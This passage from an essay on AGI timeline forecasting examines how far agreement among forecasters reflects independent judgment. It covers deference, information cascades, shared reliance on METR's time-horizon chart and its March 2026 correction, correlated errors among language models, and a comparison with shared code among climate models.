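Selection can also hide short timelines. In an old forum argument about whether a timeline of 20 years or more should be called "long", one forecaster who expected AGI soon said that people with timelines under 15 years often kept quiet, because their dates sounded crazy or because they thought it dangerous to publish their reasons. He believed information cascades were a main reason most people's timelines were so long. His evidence, which was weak, was a poll in which people's own views were notably shorter than the views they held after taking everything into account. The other person in the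 argument worried about a cascade toward short timelines. Cascades therefore don't support either date unless someone shows whom people have been copying.

### Shared training and shared employers

Even people who never defer may make the same mistakes if they learned from the same material. This is hard to measure in people but easier in AI models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that errors rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relation. When errors are equally large, n forecasters with correlation ρ are worth

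n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2. Spiro suggests overlapping training text as one reason, along with similar designs and similar fine-tuning on human feedback.

The figure probably exaggerates how far the models share a bias. Forecasters who all say 50% will all be off by 50 points in the same direction, whatever happens, because none of them knew the answer. The models are also old. Still, someone who checks a forecast against three chatbots and finds that they agree shouldn't count this as three more opinions.

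Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would produce. They also moved towards the right answers, and once Spiro allowed for this, there was no clear sign of the models' influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

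Employers' incentives are another possible common cause. Earlier studies, which Da and Huang cite, traced predictable biases in Wall Street analysts' forecasts to their banks' business and to worries about their own careers. It is much less clear whether something similar happens to AGI forecasts. One critic of short timelines says that more than five funders and people close to them all dismissed research into enhancing human intelligence because they thought timelines were too short for it to matter. If that is typical, people who expect AGI late will find it harder to get certain kinds of work funded, and fewer of them will stay in the field to be surveyed. But this is one person's account of a handful of conversations, and it is about what funders will pay for, not whether anyone changed a forecast to please them.

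### Is being persuaded a kind of copying?

Clarke's post started a discussion about what counts as deference. One commenter warned that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, a listener may believe she is weighing the reasons when she is using them as an excuse to adopt the date. Replying to a different comment, Clarke wrote that a person who finds an argument persuasive and takes it into account hasn't deferred at all. An independent impression can therefore draw on other people's arguments. On this definition, deference means relying on what other people believe and how trustworthy they seem, without engaging with their arguments.

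People disagreed about a similar question in a later forum exchange about short timelines. One participant argued that many people who expect AGI soon adopted that conclusion first and only later learned to repeat sentences that somebody else once had good reasons to write. They hadn't produced any of the reasons by trying to work out when AGI would come, so their timelines were "totally vibes based". Another participant objected that it is normal to change one's mind because of other people's arguments. Most of his own views on timelines came from other people's ideas, but he had considered them and judged whether they seemed true.

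The critic doubted that most people check arguments well enough to avoid the dangers of deference, and said that one can tell by talking to them. People who have thought the matter through can give examples that stand up to questioning, and they know which problems are still open. A third participant pointed out that people rely on deference for nearly everything they can't easily verify, and that it often works. The critic agreed up to a point, but thought AGI was a bad subject for deference because it is unusually uncertain and full of hype. Some communities are sure that COVID came from a market and others are sure that it came from a laboratory, so what "everyone" thinks may depend on whom one knows.

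Under Goldman's test, both sides have a point, and they differ on how well people distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose a critical reader accepts 70% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. Each such reader who accepts an argument multiplies the odds that it is sound by 1.75, even if she didn't think of it herself. If three of them judge separately and all accept it, a listener who started at even odds should move to about 5.4:1. The participant who defended his borrowed ideas is therefore right that evaluating an argument adds something. If people accept sound and unsound arguments equally often, as the critic thinks many do, the ratio is 1 and their agreement adds nothing.

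The trouble is that listeners mostly hear from people who were persuaded. The commenter who warned Clarke about hidden deference also pointed out that an argument has usually passed through strong filters before it reaches anyone. Suppose that ten people read the argument, three accepted it in public, and the other seven rejected it and said nothing. A reader rejects a sound argument 30% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time, so each rejection halves the odds. All ten verdicts together give

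1.75³ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.042,

which is about 24:1 *against* the argument. The listener who has heard only the three endorsements believes it is probably sound.

Arguments for short timelines do meet some public opposition. Naam has written at length about why he distrusts METR's chart, and Mowshowitz explained why he stayed below 50% for 2027. People who read their objections and still expect AGI soon have tested the argument harder than people who heard it only from friends. But an economist who glances at the chart and finds it unconvincing is unlikely to publish a forecast, so she probably won't be counted among AGI forecasters.

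## How can redundant agreement be told from convergent judgment?

A listener can examine the forecasters who published, though not the people who looked at METR's chart and kept quiet. When two forecasters name the same year, she can ask whether she could have predicted their agreement, when each formed their view, and what their reasons were. She can also ask how each reacted when the evidence changed and whether they say whose opinions they took into account, but any of these tests can mislead her.

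### Could she have predicted the second forecast?

Barnett treats an opinion as redundant if a listener could have been certain of it in advance. To apply this, a listener can guess the second forecaster's date before reading it, using only the first forecast and the chart. If he then says 2030, she learns very little if she had given that date a 90% chance, but she may learn a lot if she had given it 10%.

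Forecasts that only extend METR's trend are easy to guess. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of 2026. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. The forecaster raised this to 24 in case the trend had sped up. Going from 20 hours to 24 is only about a quarter of a doubling, or less than two months of growth at that rate, so anyone with the chart could have come close to this forecast without seeing it. The title suggests that the forecast was too low, and a second person using the same method would have made the same error.

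AGI dates are harder to guess because the chart leaves so much to judgment, but a surprising forecast isn't always informative. Chad's die roll made his exam answer impossible to predict, yet the answer added nothing to Beth's. A forecast may also surprise a listener only because she knows too little. If she doesn't know that a forecaster always copies Kokotajlo, she will mistake their agreement for two separate judgments.

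### Did the view come before the chart?

A forecaster who recorded a date before METR published its chart can't have taken the date from the chart. When readers suspected in 2025 that the *AI 2027* scenario relied on METR's trend, one of the team replied that they had formed their views on timelines and mostly finished writing before the chart came out, so it had played no part.

Lifland has since collected his and Kokotajlo's old forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), so readers can check this.

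| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, a month after METR's chart | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The record supports the team's statement for Kokotajlo. His median had been 2027 since December 2022, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, a month before the chart appeared. The statement fits Lifland less well. He moved from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025 because of the forecasting model the team published with *AI 2027*, and one of the model's two versions extended the trend in time horizons. METR's chart may therefore account for part of that one-year shift.

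The table also shows that the two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and five years apart at the start of 2025, before the chart existed. Some of these figures are rough because Lifland reconstructed them from remarks about slightly different milestones, but the chart clearly didn't cause most of the convergence.

Forecast changes made before METR published its chart can't have been caused by it, but they may still reflect older data and conversations that the forecasters had in common. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his forecast to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He moved it to 2032 that December partly because AI models had done better than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR later used RE-Bench tasks in its chart, so Lifland had already responded to performance on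 some of the chart's tasks before it came out. Kokotajlo said he changed his forecast in February 2025 mainly because of an argument developed by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic.

This evidence of independence also goes out of date. Kokotajlo and Lifland may have formed their 2025 views without METR's chart, but by April 2026 they were relying on it.

### Do the forecasters have the same reasons?

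Two forecasters who both predict AGI in 2030 may agree on every step or only on the answer. If they use the same model, a reader can find out which by swapping their inputs with each other, one at a time.

In April 2026, a reader asked Lifland why his date for an Automated Coder differed from Kokotajlo's. Lifland replied on the AI Futures Project's blog by starting with Kokotajlo's settings, which gave June 2028, and substituting his own inputs one at a time. Changing the doubling time from Kokotajlo's four months to his own 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028. He then changed the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from Kokotajlo's estimate of one year to his own of 125 years. That moved the date to December 2029, a month from the result of Lifland's full settings. Two inputs therefore explained nearly all of the gap between their model results.

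The second swap made surprisingly little difference for such a large disagreement. Going from one year to 125 years takes almost seven more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take 31 months, but in the model they took 14 months. Later doublings must come much faster in the model, so people can disagree widely about what an Automated Coder requires and still give similar dates.

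The earlier formula for accelerating growth shows how a shared model can produce part of the agreement between forecasters. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months. The forecasts of two people who start from the same horizon and accept those settings therefore can't be more than 40 months apart, whatever horizon each thinks AGI needs.

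If the reasons differ, the listener should ask whether both sets could be true. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI after six more doublings of four months each, and another after eight doublings of three months each. Both get 24 months, but they can't both be right about the doubling time or the number of doublings required. If the truth is eight doublings of four months, AGI is 32 months away, and each forecaster reached the same wrong date through a different mistake. By contrast, someone who extends METR's trend and someone who extends AI companies' revenue could both be reasoning correctly.

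Compatible routes give more support because they have fewer ways to fail together. Suppose a forecast of AGI before 2035 depends on two steps, each with a 90% chance of being sound. If either step is unsound, the forecaster is right only half the time, and people who share an unsound step all get the same answer. A listener who starts at 50% confidence should then reach the following levels.

| Forecasts of AGI before 2035 | Listener's confidence |
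|---|---|
| One forecaster | 90.5% |
| Two who share both steps | 90.5% |
| Two who share one step | 94% |
| Two who share neither step | 99% |

In this example, a second route loses most of its benefit if it shares even one step with the first. Wright makes a related point, drawing on the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who thought a theory was better supported when "different classes of facts" pointed to it. Wright argues that groups whose members have different knowledge and skills can challenge a hypothesis in more ways, so they are less likely to accept it by mistake.

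Forecasters who give the same date can also hold opposite opinions about the evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect AGI late because he thinks scores on AI benchmarks will rise slowly, or because he thinks the scores are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between the timelines of Lifland and of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. If scores then rose quickly, a forecaster who expected slow gains would have to move his date earlier, while one who distrusted the scores could keep his.

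Errors that cancel, like those of Barnett's mathematics student, are the hardest problem for this test. The listener can't detect them from a final date alone, but she may be able to if she also asks for forecasts of intermediate steps. The forecaster who expects three-month doublings must also expect time horizons to grow sixteenfold in the next year, while the one who expects four-month doublings must expect them to grow eightfold. METR's measurements a year later could show which forecaster was closer, long before AGI arrives.

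Even this won't expose a forecaster who adopted his date first and found the arguments afterwards.

### Did the forecast move when METR corrected the chart?

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation had included a penalty that made every fitted curve too shallow, which inflated the strongest models' 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier language models less.

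A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, since log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32. At one doubling every four months, a forecaster who extends the chart from its latest point should have moved his date about 1.3 months later. If he also recalculated the slope, he should have moved it further, because the correction flattened the trend. For example, if six doublings in two years became 5.7, each doubling would take about 4.2 months instead of four. For a milestone seven doublings away, the total delay would be about three months.

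In principle, a good test is how two forecasters revise their forecasts after seeing the same chart. If both move by exactly the amount the chart implies, most of their agreement comes from the chart. If one doesn't move until the other does, he is probably following the other.

In practice, it is hard to find anyone who moved their forecast later after the correction. Kokotajlo and colleagues published new forecasts a month after it, but Kokotajlo and Lifland had both shortened their timelines by about a year and a half, and the group didn't list the correction among its reasons. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) compares the forecasts of people who have published at least two. Everyone included who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Neither source rules out a small effect from the correction. A forecaster who shortened his timeline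 by 18 months might have shortened it by 19 without the correction, but we couldn't tell that from his two dates. The visualization also groups forecasts into only four dates between 2023 and April 2026, so it couldn't show a change of a few weeks.

Other news from METR probably had a larger effect. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart eleven days before the correction. Even after the correction, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with around five for Claude Opus 4.5. This increase of about 1.3 doublings was four times as large as the correction and in the opposite direction.

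The correction may not have given Kokotajlo and Lifland a reason to move their forecasts later. They define the requirement for an Automated Coder by its 80% time horizon, and according to METR, the mistake had made 80% horizons too short. Correcting it brought current models closer to the requirement. But it lengthened earlier models' horizons by more than recent ones', which makes the trend look slower. A forecaster who uses 80% horizons could therefore have moved their forecast earlier or later.

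A forecaster might also have had good reason not to react because he had already allowed for errors of this size. In METR's analysis, several other reasonable choices would have changed the results by more.

| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The March correction | Up to 20% shorter for recent models | 1.3 months |
| Fitting a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | 2.5 months |
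| Using only tasks that METR hasn't made public | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | 2.9 months |
| Adjusting for noise in the human times | Roughly 25–40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | 1.7–2.9 months |

METR's margins of error were wider still. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of 1.2 doublings, or almost five months. Some forecasters also relied on other evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* calls the jump in horizons at the start of 2026 an "unreliable measurement" and cites demonstrations of AI completing very large programming tasks as one of the main reasons for its author's update. A forecaster who reasons this way has little reason to change their forecast when METR revises the jump slightly downward.

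The test works better with larger changes. In the comments under the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader questioned another forecaster who had shortened his median timeline to fully automated AI research by about two years. The reader calculated that METR's latest trend would reach one-month tasks only about six months sooner than the forecaster had previously estimated, so METR's chart could explain about a quarter of the revision. The forecaster replied that he also now expected faster progress, more help from AI in speeding up research, and an earlier acceleration in the trend. Those were his own judgments, which nobody could have read off the chart.

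A listener can ask forecasters how much their forecasts would change if METR halved every recent time horizon, without waiting for METR to make a big mistake. Someone who simply extends the chart from its latest point should say their forecast would move about four months later. If a forecaster can't answer, they may not have used the chart at all.

### Does the forecaster say whose views he adopted?

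Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to when they gave a date for AGI. The most useful way to do this is to publish both an independent impression and a final view. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is 2036, the people he respects say 2030, and he settles on 2033. If he publishes only 2033, he seems to agree fairly closely with them. If he also publishes 2036, readers can see that he moved halfway towards them and can use 2036 when they combine his forecast with theirs.

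Few forecasters seem to do this fully. The forecaster who commented on *Broad Timelines* comes close, since he described both of his views. In August, Kokotajlo disclosed that he had partly deferred to other researchers on one input, his five-month doubling time for AI's speed-up of software engineers. Lifland and colleagues report that those researchers were Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, and that surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If Kokotajlo would otherwise have used the survey figure, deferring made his date by this method about six months later. Deferring also brought him closer to Lifland, so their agreement on this input doesn't count as two separate judgments.

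Lifland and Kokotajlo also publish their model's results separately from their "all-things-considered" forecasts. This is useful, but the difference between the two doesn't measure deference. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's date for an Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's. His date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because he made his own adjustment for the automation of hardware research and the wider economy, which the model left out.

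Honest forecasters may be unable to say where their views came from. When Lifland compiled his old forecasts, he had forgotten exactly why he had moved to 2038 by January 2024 and could only partly explain his move to 2035 later that year. Others may never have had an independent impression. Disclosure is therefore more reliable when forecasters write down their own estimates before talking to anyone and publish them later, whether or not they have changed their minds.

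### Two pairs who both say 2030

Four hypothetical forecasters all give 2030 as their median year for AGI. Maya runs a published model with its default settings and gets 2030. Tom reads her post, runs the same model with the same settings, and publishes 2030 too.

Ingrid and Ravi have studied the same METR chart but have never discussed it. Ingrid, an engineer, examines the tasks and concludes that the trend is real evidence about difficult software projects. Ravi, an economist, examines the cost of sustaining the trend and concludes that companies can afford to continue it until about 2030.

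| Test | Maya and Tom | Ingrid and Ravi |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anyone who knew Maya's settings could have predicted Tom's date | Knowing Ingrid's date and the chart, a listener might have expected Ravi to say anything from 2028 to 2045 |
| Order | Tom recorded no date before reading Maya's post | Before the chart appeared, Ingrid had said 2034 and Ravi 2045 |
| Reasons | Same steps and same inputs | Different reasons for trusting the trend, which could both be true |
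| Response to the correction | Neither changed a date | Neither changed a date |
| Disclosure | Tom doesn't mention Maya | Ravi says that his own estimate was 2031 and that he moved to 2030 after reading other forecasts |

The correction doesn't distinguish the pairs, since all four people round their forecasts to the nearest year. The other tests suggest that Tom's forecast adds nothing to Maya's, while Ravi's adds something to Ingrid's, although the listener should use his forecast of 2031 rather than the one of 2030.

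With the numbers from the earlier jury example, Maya's forecast would bring a listener to 62% confidence in AGI before 2035, and Tom's would not change that. Ingrid's and Ravi's forecasts together would bring the listener to about 71% if the two read the chart independently. But they might both have learned the rule about not betting against straight lines, and they could still do well on all five tests because neither would think to mention it. Under the earlier assumptions about a shared rule that may be unsound, the listener should reach only about 65%.

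### Climate models with common code

Climate scientists have the same problem with the computer models they use to project global warming. Dozens of research centres run these models, but the centres share code and build new models from old ones. If two models contain the same faulty description of clouds, they may produce the same wrong estimate of warming.

Researchers can trace the shared parts of climate models by reconstructing the models' family tree. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) used published descriptions to trace the ancestry of 167 models and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often behaved alike. The newest generation of models had seemed more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the previous one, but part of the difference disappeared when the researchers gave less weight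 to models with many close relatives.

In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2011) compared the models' errors instead of their code. They tested 24 models on the climate of the twentieth century and estimated that together they were worth only about eight independent models. Even models from different centres had similar errors. By the formula used earlier for the three language models, an average correlation of 0.09 would be enough to reduce 24 models to the equivalent of about eight. Pennell and Reichler warned that the usual ways of interpreting groups of models could make climate predictions overconfident.

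The philosopher Wendy Parker was more sceptical in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She examined several arguments for trusting a prediction more because today's models agree on it, and found that the models didn't meet the conditions those arguments require. Scientists therefore can't treat each additional model that agrees as a fresh confirmation. The predictions may still be true, and basic physics and measurements of past warming also support them.

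Shared influences are harder to trace among AGI forecasters than among climate models because nobody can inspect the code behind a person's judgment. Published models and citations would reveal some of these influences, and forecasters could reveal more by disclosing whom they defer to. Comparing errors may be more practical. Nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive until it does, but many of the same people also predict benchmark scores for the coming year. Epoch AI has compared such predictions with what happened in 2025. If forecasters who agree about AGI also tend to miss in the same direction on these short-term questions, a listener has reason to count them as fewer independent forecasts.
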